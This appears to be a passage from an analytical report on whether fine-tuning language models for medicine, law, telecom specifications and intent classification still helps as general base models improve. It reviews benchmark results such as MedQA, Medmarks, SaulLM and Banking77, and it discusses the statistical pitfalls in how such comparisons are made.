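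Surprisingly, GPT-4 did better with reasoning examples it had written itself than with those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. It scored 83.8% with the clinicians' examples, three points less than with its own. GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps, and Nori and colleagues suggest that they may also have better suited the model's strengths and weaknesses.

To avoid tuning the method to the test, the team set aside a fifth of each of nine medical datasets until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions, slightly higher than its 90.6% on the ones they had worked with. They could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen MedQA questions in pretraining, although a test for memorisation found no sign of it.

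### Whether tuning GPT-4 would have helped

| Model | Medical tuning | Prompting | MedQA score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | none | five examples | 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM | none | reasoning, 11 votes | 67.6 |
| Med-PaLM (exam version) | 100 learned vectors | reasoning and voting | 67.2 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | full fine-tuning | five examples | 79.7 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | full fine-tuning | reasoning, 11 votes | 83.7 |
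| Med-PaLM 2 | full fine-tuning | ensemble refinement | 85.4 |
| Med-PaLM 2 (MedQA only) | full fine-tuning | best result | 86.5 |
| GPT-4 | none known | five examples | 81.4 |
| GPT-4-base | none known | five examples | 86.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | none known | Medprompt | 90.2 |

Medprompt scored 3.7 points higher than the best version of Med-PaLM 2, making 27% fewer errors, and used five model calls per question where ensemble refinement used 44. Getting the highest exam score in late 2023 therefore didn't require a medically tuned model, although many people had assumed that a generalist couldn't match a specialist without intensive training in the field.

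But the comparison used different base models: GPT-4 with heavy prompting, and PaLM 2 with both fine-tuning and heavy prompting. Neither team fine-tuned GPT-4 on medical data, so the results don't show how much that would have added. Nori and colleagues write that fine-tuning may work well alongside prompting.

Fine-tuning GPT-4 on MedQA's training questions, much the same data that Google had used to fine-tune Med-PaLM 2, might have added little, because Medprompt already put examples from those questions in the prompt. Nori and colleagues go too far when they write that having GPT-4 write its own reasoning "removes dependency on special human expertise and medical datasets". No clinician had to write explanations, but the method still needed thousands of medical questions with correct answers.

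There are also reasons to think that tuning could have helped. Medprompt raised scores over plain prompting by an average of 7.3 points in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, about the same as the 7.1 points it added in medicine. It seems to help the model reason and take exams rather than supply medical knowledge, so fine-tuning may still have been able to teach GPT-4 facts it lacked. Prompting also doesn't necessarily eliminate the gain from tuning. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* finds that the lead of Google's medical model, MedGemma 27B, over its base, Gemma, grew from 4.6 points with direct answers to 15.7 with voting.

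Some of the rise from 81.4% to 90.2% may be due to a newer model rather than Medprompt. The 81.4% came from the first GPT-4, but *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version.

### MedQA near its ceiling

The lead changed twice more in 2024. Google's Med-Gemini, which combined medical fine-tuning with web search, reached 91.1% on MedQA. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview the MedQA questions with a plain prompt and no examples. It scored 96.0%, almost six points more than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, and cost less to run.

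"From Medprompt to o1" concluded that reasoning models such as o1-preview have less need of Medprompt. Including five worked examples in the prompt lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA. A prompt tailored to the task helped a little, and only voting gave a consistent gain across the benchmarks. Written reasoning had been the most valuable part of Medprompt, and OpenAI had trained o1-preview to do it unprompted. In that sense fine-tuning did eventually outperform prompting, but the training was in general reasoning rather than medicine.

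Elaborate prompting still helped cheaper models. GPT-4o scored 84.4% with a plain prompt and about 92% with Medprompt, which cost roughly $50 for the whole test. Voting over five runs of o1-preview scored about 96% and cost roughly $500.

A score of 96.0% leaves about 51 wrong answers, some of which may be due to flaws in the exam. Google researchers checked MedQA while developing Med-Gemini and found that a small but notable share of the questions had wrong labels, missing information or ambiguous wording. Nori and colleagues think o1-preview may have reached the highest score that these flaws allow.

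If 3% of MedQA's answer key is wrong, o1-preview made only about 13 real mistakes. A medically fine-tuned version that made half as many would be twice as reliable on the questions with correct keys, but it would score only about half a point higher. That difference would be hard to detect, because the sampling error on a score of 96% is about one point either way. A run of small gains on MedQA since 2024 would therefore be almost no evidence of whether medical fine-tuning has stopped working.

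Other exams suggest that o1-preview's improvement was real. On Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the model's training data ended, it scored 98.2%, against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Both results are again close to the maximum. Scores can also stop rising well below 100%, even as models improve. On official practice questions for the third step of the American exam, GPT-4 scored 81.3%, GPT-4o 80.6% and o1-preview 80.7%, perhaps because some of the questions depend on a picture that the models never saw or have faulty answers.

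Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Singhal and colleagues had Med-PaLM 2, general physicians and specialists answer 20 questions that specialists at Stanford had sent to a consultation service while treating patients. Specialist judges preferred the model's answers to the general physicians' 65% of the time, but they preferred other specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. Twenty questions are too few to measure a small gain from fine-tuning, but a larger set of this kind could measure one.

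## Medicine: adapted models against their own base models

Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 started from different base models, so comparing them couldn't show how much medical training added to either. With open models, anyone can download both a medical model and its base model and compare the two. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* for seven medical language models built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, general models from Meta and Mistral AI. The medical training for at least five of the seven included papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical research. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) extended the study to ten language models and added tests that use hospital records.

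Developers had seldom compared their medical models carefully with the base models. The extended version covers nine model families, two of which also handle images. The developers of six had made this comparison, but none had tested whether the difference could be due to chance. Some comparisons were uneven. The developers of Meditron-70B, for example, fine-tuned it on a set of medical exam questions and then compared it with a rival that had no such tuning.

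### How the paired test worked

A language model's score can change a lot with trivial features of the prompt, so Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each model separately. For each test, they combined eleven prompt layouts (ten random and one default) with ten sets of three worked examples, making 110 combinations. They tried each combination on up to 500 practice questions and used the most accurate one for the real test. For medical models that came with a recommended layout, they searched only over the examples, which if anything put those models at a slight disadvantage.

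They then compared the two models question by question:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - b_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of test questions, *mᵢ* is 1 if the medical model answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *bᵢ* is the same for the base. To see how much Δ could vary by chance, the researchers recalculated it on 10,000 random samples of *n* test questions, allowing repeats within each sample. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of the results lay entirely above zero, a loss if it lay entirely below, and a tie otherwise.

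In the first version, with three examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 12.1% of cases, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. A case is one pair of models compared on one test. These figures average the seven models' rates, while the extended version pools the cases, so its numbers differ slightly.

| Setting | Cases | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
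| Medical knowledge, three examples | 89 | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| The same, with the answer restricted to an option letter | 89 | 11.2 | 74.2 | 14.6 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 30 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| The same, with the answer restricted to an option letter | 30 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both models | 26 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both models | 75 | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

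More than half of the losses on medical knowledge seem to come from models that had become worse at giving an answer in the required form, so the losses don't show that medical training destroyed what the models knew. When the researchers restricted every model to the option letters, the losses fell from 34 to 13, while the number of wins barely changed. Two small models, Meditron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B, account for 22 of the original 34 losses.

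Many of the ties could also hide gains or losses of several points, because most of the tests are small. Nine of the thirteen knowledge tests are medical subjects from MMLU with between 100 and 310 questions each. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions in a 100-question test, one model needs a lead of about nine points to win. On MedQA, which has 1,273 questions, a lead of about two and a half points would be enough.

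These results show no clear link between the strength of the base model and the benefit of medical training. BioMistral-7B was the only medical model with more wins than losses both with and without examples in the prompt, and its base was a fairly weak early version of Mistral 7B. This fits the idea that weak models have more to gain, but the two models that lost most often were also built on small models, versions of Llama 2 7B. OpenBioLLM-70B, built on the much stronger Llama 3 70B, won four knowledge tests and lost none when given three examples, but won one and lost three without examples.

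The medical models did even worse on clinical notes, with 8 wins and 17 losses in 30 cases. Whole notes would have filled most models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the tests with examples used only three datasets of short extracts. In one, the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage in a note, and in the other two it identifies what an abbreviation stands for. Jeong and colleagues point out that clinical notes differ from journal articles in content and style, with more jargon and grammatical errors. Training a model on many papers might therefore not make it better at notes.

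Leaving examples out of the prompt also let the researchers use whole notes. In this setting, the medical models won 28% of cases and lost 36%. Two of them, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B, accounted for 13 of the 21 wins, with gains of around 20 points on some tests. Both started from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, and both were trained on questions and conversations as well as papers. They had probably learned to respond to requests, which their base model often failed to do. The researchers think the test may overstate the medical benefit in such cases.

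### Why a shared prompt favours the medical model

Clinical-Camel-70B's results against Llama 2 depended heavily on the prompt. When each model received three examples and its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel won none of the knowledge tests and lost 36%. When Jeong and colleagues instead gave Llama 2 the prompts they had selected for Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel won 54.5% and lost none. On one test, the selected prompts differed mainly in punctuation. Clinical-Camel did best with the word "Question" between asterisks, and Llama 2 did best with three hash signs before it.

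A simple model explains the reversal. Write the score of model *M* with prompt *p* as

$$s(M,p) = a_M + e(M,p)$$

where *a* is the model's average score over all the prompts and *e* is the amount by which this prompt helps or hurts it. Choosing the best of 110 prompts for the medical model picks a large positive *e*. The best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another, so the base gets a more or less ordinary *e* from the same choice. If *e* has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 110 prompts beats the average by about 5 points. Two equally good models would then appear to be 5 points apart. If the researchers choose a prompt for each model, both get a similar bonus and most of it cancels.

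Ignoring chance also makes medical training look more effective than it is, because differences that could be due to chance count as wins for one side or the other. When Jeong and colleagues chose prompts only for the medical models and counted any lead as a win, those models' win rate without examples rose from 9.4% to 70.5% on the same test questions. A developer who used this common procedure in good faith could have reported that medical training usually works.

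Headroom is the gain from fine-tuning when both models are tested equally well, so it excludes any advantage that disappears once someone rewrites the base model's prompt. Users don't try out 110 prompts, though, so a medical model that works well with its developer's prompt may be more convenient for a buyer who won't adapt prompts.

### After fine-tuning both models

The researchers next trained both models in each pair on the practice questions for each test, using low-rank adapters, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. They searched for good settings for each model separately. On medical knowledge, the medical models beat their base models in 14 of 26 cases and lost in none, with an average gain of 1.6 points. Continued pretraining on medical text had evidently taught the models something useful, even though it rarely showed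 in their untuned scores.

Part of the jump in the win rate, from 12% to 54%, may come from the choice of tests. The researchers left out the MMLU subjects because they have only five training questions each. That removed the small tests, on which a modest lead counts as a tie. On the larger tests that remained, a gain of a point or two can be statistically significant.

On clinical notes, the adapted models tied with their base models in 68 of 75 cases, but there was still headroom for fine-tuning. Jeong and colleagues report that models of every size often did poorly on these tests before training on the task and uniformly well after it. The base models had plenty to gain from labelled examples, and earlier training on medical papers made almost no difference.

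The medical models fine-tuned from newer bases had lower win rates. The two OpenBioLLM models, built on Llama 3, won three of eight cases, while the four models built on Llama 2 won nine of fourteen. This is consistent with shrinking headroom, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. OpenBioLLM's training recipe may also have been worse, which is hard to check because its developers haven't disclosed their training data.

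The most likely reason for the small gains is that the base models had already trained on much of the material. Meta and Mistral don't publish full lists of their training data, but open collections that developers commonly use for pretraining often include PubMed papers. If the base models' training data included them too, the study measures the value of training on the same papers again. Its result is a lower bound on medical headroom, and probably a loose one, because the added training contained little new material. The tests also had fixed answers, so the study doesn't show whether medical training improved longer replies to doctors or patients.

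### The Medmarks pairs

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested a later generation of medical models and found gains over the base model in most pairs. They ran a suite of 30 public benchmarks on 61 models in 71 configurations. The verifiable part of the suite covers exam questions, calculations and hospital diagnosis codes, all of which have definite answers. The open-ended part includes writing up consultations and answering patients' questions, and other language models grade the replies.

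They report win rates rather than accuracy. On each test *d*, a model's win rate *w* is the share of the other models that it beats, with a tie counting as half a win. The overall figure gives somewhat more weight to tests with more questions, *N*:

$$W(m) = \frac{\sum_d \log(N_d)\, w_d(m)}{\sum_d \log(N_d)}$$

The table below lists the five pairs on the verifiable tests, from the weakest base model to the strongest. The last column is the medical model's computing time on these tests divided by its base model's.

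| Base model | Medical model | Base win rate | Medical win rate | Change | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | +0.057 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | +0.041 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 | +0.052 | 8.2 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 | +0.035 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 | −0.005 | 0.6 |

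The Chinese company Baichuan built its two models on Alibaba's Qwen base models. AntAngelMed is a Chinese medical model with 100 billion parameters.

The gains are too large to be explained by random variation between runs. Warner and colleagues tested Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking at its normal numerical precision and in two 8-bit versions that should behave almost identically, and the three win rates were within 0.0014 of one another. By that standard, even Baichuan-M3's small decline may be real, although a different selection of tests could easily reverse it.

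### Whether the gain falls as the base improves

In the table, the gain falls as the base model gets stronger, with only Baichuan-M2 out of order. But if gain and base strength were unrelated, five pairs of models would still show a trend at least this consistent, in one direction or the other, about one time in twelve. The pattern is a fair reason to run a larger study but poor grounds for extrapolating to stronger models.

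The Baichuan-M2 pair is also doubtful, because Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before answering and Qwen2.5 32B doesn't. General training in reasoning can raise a medical score by itself. For instance, Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking has a win rate 0.027 higher than its non-reasoning version. If reasoning helped Baichuan-M2 as much, about half of its gain had little to do with medicine. Without this pair, the other four are in perfect order, but that would also happen by chance one time in twelve.

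*Medmarks* is also inconsistent about one pair. A shorter table gives Ling Flash 2.0 a win rate of 0.487 and AntAngelMed 0.489, a gain of only 0.002. For the other models, this table and the full ranking differ by less than 0.01. The main text and the full ranking agree on higher figures for the pair, so the shorter table may be out of date. If it were right, the decline would look much less regular, because Baichuan-M2 gained 0.052 from a base of similar strength.

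Win rates make a trend even harder to judge because they depend on the other models in the ranking. Under the formula, a small improvement moves a model past many others where scores are close together and past few where they are spread out. The published win rates are also more tightly bunched than the formula would normally produce, with the overall leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at only 0.663. It isn't clear how many points of accuracy a change of 0.05 represents, so nobody can convert these gains into log-odds of a correct answer.

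Another possible explanation is computing time. The four medical models that gained used four to nine times as much computing time as their bases, and Baichuan-M3, which didn't gain, used 40% less. Ranking the five pairs by relative computing time gives the same order as ranking them by gain, whereas ranking them by base strength does not. A later 4-billion-parameter model, MedGemma 1.5, breaks the pattern slightly, with a gain of 0.055 for 5.9 times the computing time. Most of the extra time presumably went into longer answers, though Warner and colleagues warn that they didn't optimise the software for every model.

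More computing time can produce gains of this size without any change to the weights. Switching the reasoning setting on OpenAI's gpt-oss models from low to high raised the 20-billion-parameter version's win rate by 0.054, almost as much as the best medical fine-tuning did, and the 120-billion version's by 0.034. MedGemma and Gemma also used different sampling settings, because Warner and colleagues followed each developer's recommendations. MedGemma always generated the most probable next token, while Gemma sampled at random from the likely ones.

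Learning to reason for longer about a medical question is a real result of fine-tuning, so it would be wrong to subtract all of the gain that comes from it. But headroom is defined under equal testing, so a fair comparison would let the base model use as much computation, for example by voting over several answers. That needn't favour the base. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, voting widened MedGemma 27B's lead over Gemma. Baichuan-M3 nearly matched its base with 40% less computing time, and might have beaten it given equal time.

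### Different training and different tests

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different kinds of training. Most of the models that Jeong and colleagues examined were trained further on medical papers, sometimes with exam questions or conversations mixed in. Baichuan relied on reinforcement learning with a large verifier system, software that scores the model's answers during training. This kind of training can reward a sound diagnosis or a useful question to the patient, and it can help even a base model already trained on every paper on the subject, as long as that model sometimes succeeds on its own.

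Better recipes therefore seem to have produced gains on base models stronger than Llama 2. This counts against the simplest account of shrinking headroom, in which general pretraining covers a field so well that fine-tuning has nothing to add. But it doesn't show that headroom grew, since no one applied Baichuan's recipe to Llama 2 or the earlier recipes to Qwen3.

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, studied three more medical models, built on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5. They report that fine-tuning generally improved scores on medical tasks. When they fed medical papers to the medical and general models, about the same proportion of internal units became active in both, and they were largely the same units. The researchers had expected the medical models to use more. This suggests that medical tuning mostly redirects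 abilities the base already has, but the evidence is not conclusive, because a small change in a model's weights can have a large effect on its answers.

The two studies also handled prompts and exam questions differently. Warner and colleagues used one prompt per benchmark for every model. They didn't choose it to suit the medical models, so it shouldn't favour them in the way that Jeong and colleagues describe, but it may by chance suit either a medical model or its base model better. Their scoring program also accepts answers in several forms, partly because medical models tended to ignore formatting instructions. Jeong and colleagues left a medical model out of a test if its developers had trained it on that test's practice questions. The verifiable part of Medmarks includes MedQA and three other benchmarks with public training questions, so some of the gain there may come from familiarity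 with those tests.

Baichuan-M3 did better than its base, Qwen3 235B, on the open-ended tests, with a win rate of 0.568 against 0.516. This gain was as large as Baichuan-M2's on the verifiable tests. A developer who had tested Baichuan-M3 only on exam questions and calculations would have concluded that medical training had added nothing to a strong base. The training was meant to improve how the model questions patients and reaches decisions, so a benefit in written replies is unsurprising. However, Warner and colleagues think that the training also made Baichuan-M3 lose its base's ability to use tools such as a calculator.

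Doctors need to check the open-ended gain, because language models judged the replies, and a model trained against automatic scoring may learn to write what such judges score highly, such as a long and thorough list of possibilities. The win rate here also compares only twelve models instead of 71 configurations, so the same change in win rate may not mean the same improvement. Qwen3 235B and Baichuan-M3 are the only base and adapted pair in the open-ended ranking, so these tests can't yet show a trend.

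General models still overtake medical models as quickly as they did in 2023. Baichuan-M2 gained 0.052 over Qwen2.5 32B, but Alibaba's newer Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking, which has no medical specialisation, then narrowly beat it on the verifiable tests, 0.559 to 0.552. Baichuan-M2 stayed ahead on the open-ended tests, 0.476 to 0.413. Warner and colleagues expect further gains from adapting the best general models. The results for Baichuan-M3, which started from the strongest base of the five, support this expectation on open-ended tasks but not on verifiable ones.

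A cleaner test would apply the same recipe to base models of different strengths and give every model the same computing time. The suite makes this fairly easy because eight of its benchmarks come with training questions and a program that scores the answers. Warner and colleagues did a preliminary run using reinforcement learning on medical calculations, exam questions and diagnoses, but they used only one base model, a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters.

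## Law and other fields: one training recipe on small and large bases

In the medical studies, the recipe and the base model changed together, so nobody could tell which one changed the gain. A few studies in law and other fields apply nearly the same training to bases of different sizes. In some, larger bases gained at least as much as smaller ones, and in others they gained much less. The amount and quality of training data probably explain much of the difference.

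### The same web text for four sizes of Qwen2.5

In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They expected specialisation to matter less as models grew, because a large model should have room for both specialised and general knowledge.

The training text came from Portuguese pages in a large web collection. GPT-4o rated a sample of the pages from 0 to 5 for how much legal, medical or accounting content they had, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scored the rest. Each filtered set contained 8.4 billion tokens, and the unfiltered pages contained about 58 billion. Every model trained on 58.7 billion tokens, so the general models went through all the pages once, including the legal ones, while each specialist went through its own filtered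 set seven times.

The tests were Brazil's bar exam, its exam for foreign-trained doctors and its accountancy exam, all from 2023 and 2024. Malaquias Junior and colleagues report perplexity instead of accuracy, because accuracy can hide gradual trends. For a single question,

$$\text{PPL} = 2^{-\log_2 P} = \frac{1}{P}$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. A model that rates four options equally has a perplexity of 4, and one that is certain of the right answer has a perplexity of 1. A model's score is its average over all the questions, and lower is better.

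The specialists beat the general models at every size in all three fields. Their lead showed no clear trend with size in law and appeared to widen in medicine and accounting, so the expected decline didn't happen. The widening may come from poor data. The collection had few medical or accounting pages, so the researchers accepted medical pages that scored above 1.4 and accounting pages that scored above 1.0, but required legal pages to score above 3. They suspect that with more genuine medical and accounting text, the lead in those fields would have been as steady as in law.

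A steady gap in perplexity is a growing gap in log-odds. For a single question,

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = -\ln(\text{PPL}-1)$$

so cutting perplexity from 3.0 to 2.5 adds 0.29 to the log-odds, while cutting it from 2.0 to 1.5 adds 0.69. If the legal gap stayed the same while larger models brought both perplexities down, specialisation was worth more to the larger models in log-odds. This is only a rough guide for a whole exam, because a few confident mistakes can dominate an average of 1/*P*. A question on which the model gives the right answer a 1% chance counts for as much as fifty questions at 50%.

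The legal models' advantage might have come from the filter picking better-written pages, so the researchers also tested the legal and general models on Portuguese exams in other subjects. The general models did better on those exams, which suggests that the legal models' advantage came from the pages' legal content.

### What the compute ratio measures

The study's most striking result is that the compute advantage of legal specialisation rose with size, from 1.6 times to 4.3 times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If a model has *N* parameters, and its general and specialist versions reach their best legal scores after *D_g* and *D_s* tokens, the ratio of compute is

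$$\frac{C_g}{C_s} = \frac{6ND_g}{6ND_s} = \frac{D_g}{D_s}$$

The smallest specialist performed best after 33.6 billion tokens, and the largest after 12.6 billion. Multiplying these figures by the ratios shows that the general models peaked at about 54 billion tokens at both sizes, so nearly all of the rise in the ratio comes from the larger specialist peaking sooner.

The large specialist may have peaked sooner because it learned the legal text faster. Repetition may also have begun to harm it earlier, since 33.6 billion tokens is four passes through the legal corpus and 12.6 billion is only one and a half. Larger models tend to memorise repeated text more readily, and this can make them overconfident on new questions, which raises their perplexity. The ratio may have risen partly because 8.4 billion tokens were too few for a 14-billion-parameter model. With a bigger legal corpus, the large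 specialist might have peaked later and at a better score.

The ratio also differs from a compute-equivalent gain, which compares the compute needed to reach the same score. The specialists' best scores were better than the general models', so the largest general model would have needed more than 4.3 times as much compute to match the specialists, if it could at all. But a developer saves this compute only by knowing when to stop training, and the researchers used the exam itself to find the best stopping point.

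These results also don't measure headroom directly. Malaquias Junior and colleagues plot the scores of the untouched Qwen2.5 models, but they mainly compare two kinds of further training. The specialist's lead over the general model understates the base's headroom if training on general Portuguese text raised the base's bar exam score, and overstates it if that training lowered the score.

Four sizes and one web collection are also weak evidence for a trend, as the researchers acknowledge. The same developer released all four bases on the same day, so the study tests the effect of a larger base but not of a newer one. A newer base may have been pretrained on more legal text, which could reduce its headroom even if size doesn't.

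### SaulLM at 7, 54 and 141 billion parameters

The legal AI company Equall trained three sizes of legal model on bases from Mistral AI. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) describe the smallest in *SaulLM-7B*. They continued the pretraining of Mistral 7B on 30 billion tokens of English-language legal text, such as court opinions, statutes and company filings. They tested the model on LegalBench-Instruct, a set of legal reasoning tasks whose prompts they had rewritten because the original scoring often failed correct but wordy answers. SaulLM-7B beat Mistral 7B even before Equall trained it to follow instructions.

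In *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) then applied a much larger recipe to two of Mistral AI's Mixtral models. The legal corpus had over 540 billion tokens according to the preprint, and over 400 billion according to the version published at the NeurIPS conference. By either figure, the step from 7 to 54 billion parameters came with more than ten times as much legal text, so a larger gain at 54 billion couldn't be attributed to the base model alone.

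The two larger models make a better comparison. They were trained on the same legal corpus in the same three stages: continued pretraining, supervised training on instructions, and preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answers that a judge rated higher. But for each model, a Mixtral model of the same size generated the legal conversations used in the second stage, so the larger SaulLM also trained on a stronger model's output.

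Both models beat the standard Mixtral chat model of their own size on LegalBench-Instruct. Mistral AI's instruction training differed from Equall's, so this lead doesn't isolate the effect of the legal text. To isolate that effect, Colombo and colleagues gave the 54-billion-parameter Mixtral their own instruction and preference training without the legal pretraining. The version with legal pretraining scored about 7% higher, with similar gains in all five task categories. The researchers report this comparison only for the smaller base, so it can't show whether the gain grows or shrinks with base size.

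A gain of that size is surprising because most of the text was public and, as Colombo and colleagues acknowledge, Mixtral had probably already been trained on much of it. In medicine, further training on papers that were probably already in the base's training data added only 1.6 points once both models had been trained on the task. The difference may be because about 400 billion of Equall's tokens came from legal web pages, and a general developer may have used only a small share of those pages. Training loss was also still falling on both bases when continued pretraining ended, so neither had learned all it could from the corpus.

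Preference training helped the 54-billion-parameter model on most kinds of task but lowered its scores on some that involved interpreting legal text, often because the model had become wordier and the scoring program could no longer find its answer. Colombo and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the benchmark, although a law firm that feeds the answers into other software would have the same problem. Both models were slightly worse than the standard Mixtral and Llama 3 chat models at following general instructions.

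The larger SaulLM didn't always beat the smaller one either. The smaller model, with 54 billion parameters, did better on 18% of the tasks that ask for a legal conclusion, 24% of the interpretation tasks and 25% of the tasks about rules. It never did better at spotting legal issues or analysing rhetoric. Both models were fine-tuned, so these reversals could come from the Mixtral bases, the tuning or chance, and they don't show that the larger base gained less.

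### Telecom specifications

Two other studies found that larger bases gained less from the same data. Mobile networks follow specifications from 3GPP, an international standards body, and engineers correct these through change requests, which contain the old text, the new text and the reason for the change. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, trained models on past requests and tested them on 200 others about security. In the hardest task, the model sees only the old text and must find the weakness. In an easier one, it sees both versions and explains what the change fixes. GPT-4o graded the answers against the engineers' own.

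Before tuning, Llama 3.1 8B could explain about 60 of the 200 changes within five attempts, and Llama 3.1 70B about 76. After training on the same security-related requests, the two ended at similar levels. When two models finish at the same level, the one that started lower has gained more, whether the gain is measured in points, log-odds or share of errors removed. In a related experiment, the 8B model reached 124 after this kind of training. If the 70B model ended there too, the 8B model could explain 64 more changes than before tuning (a gain of 1.35 in log-odds) and the 70B model 48 more (0.98).

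The harder task doesn't show the same pattern, because the larger model didn't start ahead. Before tuning, the 8B model found about 18 weaknesses and the 70B model found 16. If the two models also performed equally after tuning on this task, their headroom was about the same.

Dong and colleagues conclude that data quality, rather than model size, was the main limit in such cases, and their other experiments support this. Engineers usually give their reasons in a line or two, and training on the original requests made the models worse. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o expand each reason into five versions of a full explanation, and both Llama models learned from these. Explanations from more capable models generally produced better results.

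The Llama models could score higher than their teacher, GPT-4o, because GPT-4o had the engineers' answers when it wrote the explanations. An 8B model that had also gone through two earlier stages of telecom training found about 58 weaknesses in five attempts, twice GPT-4o's 29.

The models still performed at different levels after tuning. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers tuned on the same requests through OpenAI's service, stayed ahead of both Llama models, especially at finding weaknesses. It had also been ahead before tuning, finding 31 weaknesses and explaining 82 changes.

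### Banking77 and the tests around it

In *LLM-as-Jev* (October 2026), Li and Wagle trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-4B, which have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to pick one option from a list, as a company's software might do when it routes a customer's message. In one of their tests, Banking77, the model has to identify which of 77 intentions lies behind each of 3,080 messages to a bank. The training set in the table below had 12,000 examples, a thousand from each of twelve datasets. Three of the datasets were about customers' or users' intentions in other settings, and the rest covered reasoning and long documents. None of the examples came from Banking77.

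| Test | Base | Before (%) | After (%) | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 0.6B | 22.2 | 60.5 | +38.3 | +1.68 |
| Banking77 | 4B | 69.0 | 75.2 | +6.2 | +0.31 |
| Average of six general tests | 0.6B | 57.9 | 59.1 | +1.2 | +0.05 |
| Average of six general tests | 4B | 78.6 | 78.9 | +0.3 | +0.02 |
| JevBench | 0.6B | 56.7 | 58.0 | +1.3 | +0.05 |
| JevBench | 4B | 81.4 | 80.1 | −1.3 | −0.08 |

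On Banking77, the small model gained far more by every measure. Tuning removed about half of its errors and a fifth of the 4B model's. The small model probably had trouble matching a message to one entry in a long numbered list, and training on the other sets of intentions gave it practice at that. The test's maximum score can't explain the difference between the two models, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.0% without tuning, well above the tuned 4B model. Unreadable answers can't explain it either, because Li and Wagle took the valid option the model rated most probable as its answer.

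Neither model gained much outside the domains in its training set. On JevBench, a mixed set of 231 decisions, both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The 4B model still had room to improve there, since it scored 94.8% without tuning when it could reason for up to 4,096 tokens before answering. When Li and Wagle trained low-rank adapters instead of the whole model, the 4B model reached 84.0% and the small model reached 61.0%. Both gains are 0.18 in log-odds, but they amount to only six questions for the 4B model and ten for the small one.

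The training wasn't quite the same for both bases. Li and Wagle trained the 4B model with less than half the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) they used for the other base, which may have reduced its gain. Qwen3.5 is also newer than Qwen3, so the larger base probably had better pretraining as well as more parameters.

### Why limited data brings models together

A simple count shows how one dataset can help a weak base more than a strong one. Let *K* be the share of test questions that a base can already answer, *L* the share that it can learn to answer from the training data, and *O* the overlap between the two. If fine-tuning destroys nothing, the tuned score is *K* + *L* − *O*, and the gain is

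$$H = L - O$$

A stronger base usually has a larger overlap (*O*), because it has already learned more of what is in the fine-tuning data. It may also have a larger *L*, because it can learn more from the same examples. As the base improves, headroom grows if *L* rises faster than *O* and shrinks if *L* rises more slowly.

Suppose the data can teach any model to answer 50 of the 100 questions on a test. A small base can already answer 20 questions, including 15 of those 50, so it gains 35 and ends at 55. A large base can already answer 60, including 40 of the 50, so it gains 10 and ends at 70. The gap falls from 40 points to 15, much as the gap on Banking77 fell from 47 to 15.

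Even a weak base can learn most of what a small or simple dataset contains. *L* then hardly rises with the strength of the base, while *O* keeps rising. In the extreme case, neither base has any useful knowledge beyond the data, so both end at *L*. Training models to imitate the same answers can also make them perform more alike, by replacing better answers that a strong model would have given. Some of this may have happened to the two Llama models, which both learned to write explanations like GPT-4o's.

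A large and difficult corpus gives a stronger base more to learn. The two Mixtral models were still improving after hundreds of billions of legal tokens, so in their case *L* had room to rise with the size of the base. The Brazilian result is in between. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 performed best after one and a half passes over its legal text, which suggests that it was running short of material, but its lead over the general model had not clearly shrunk.

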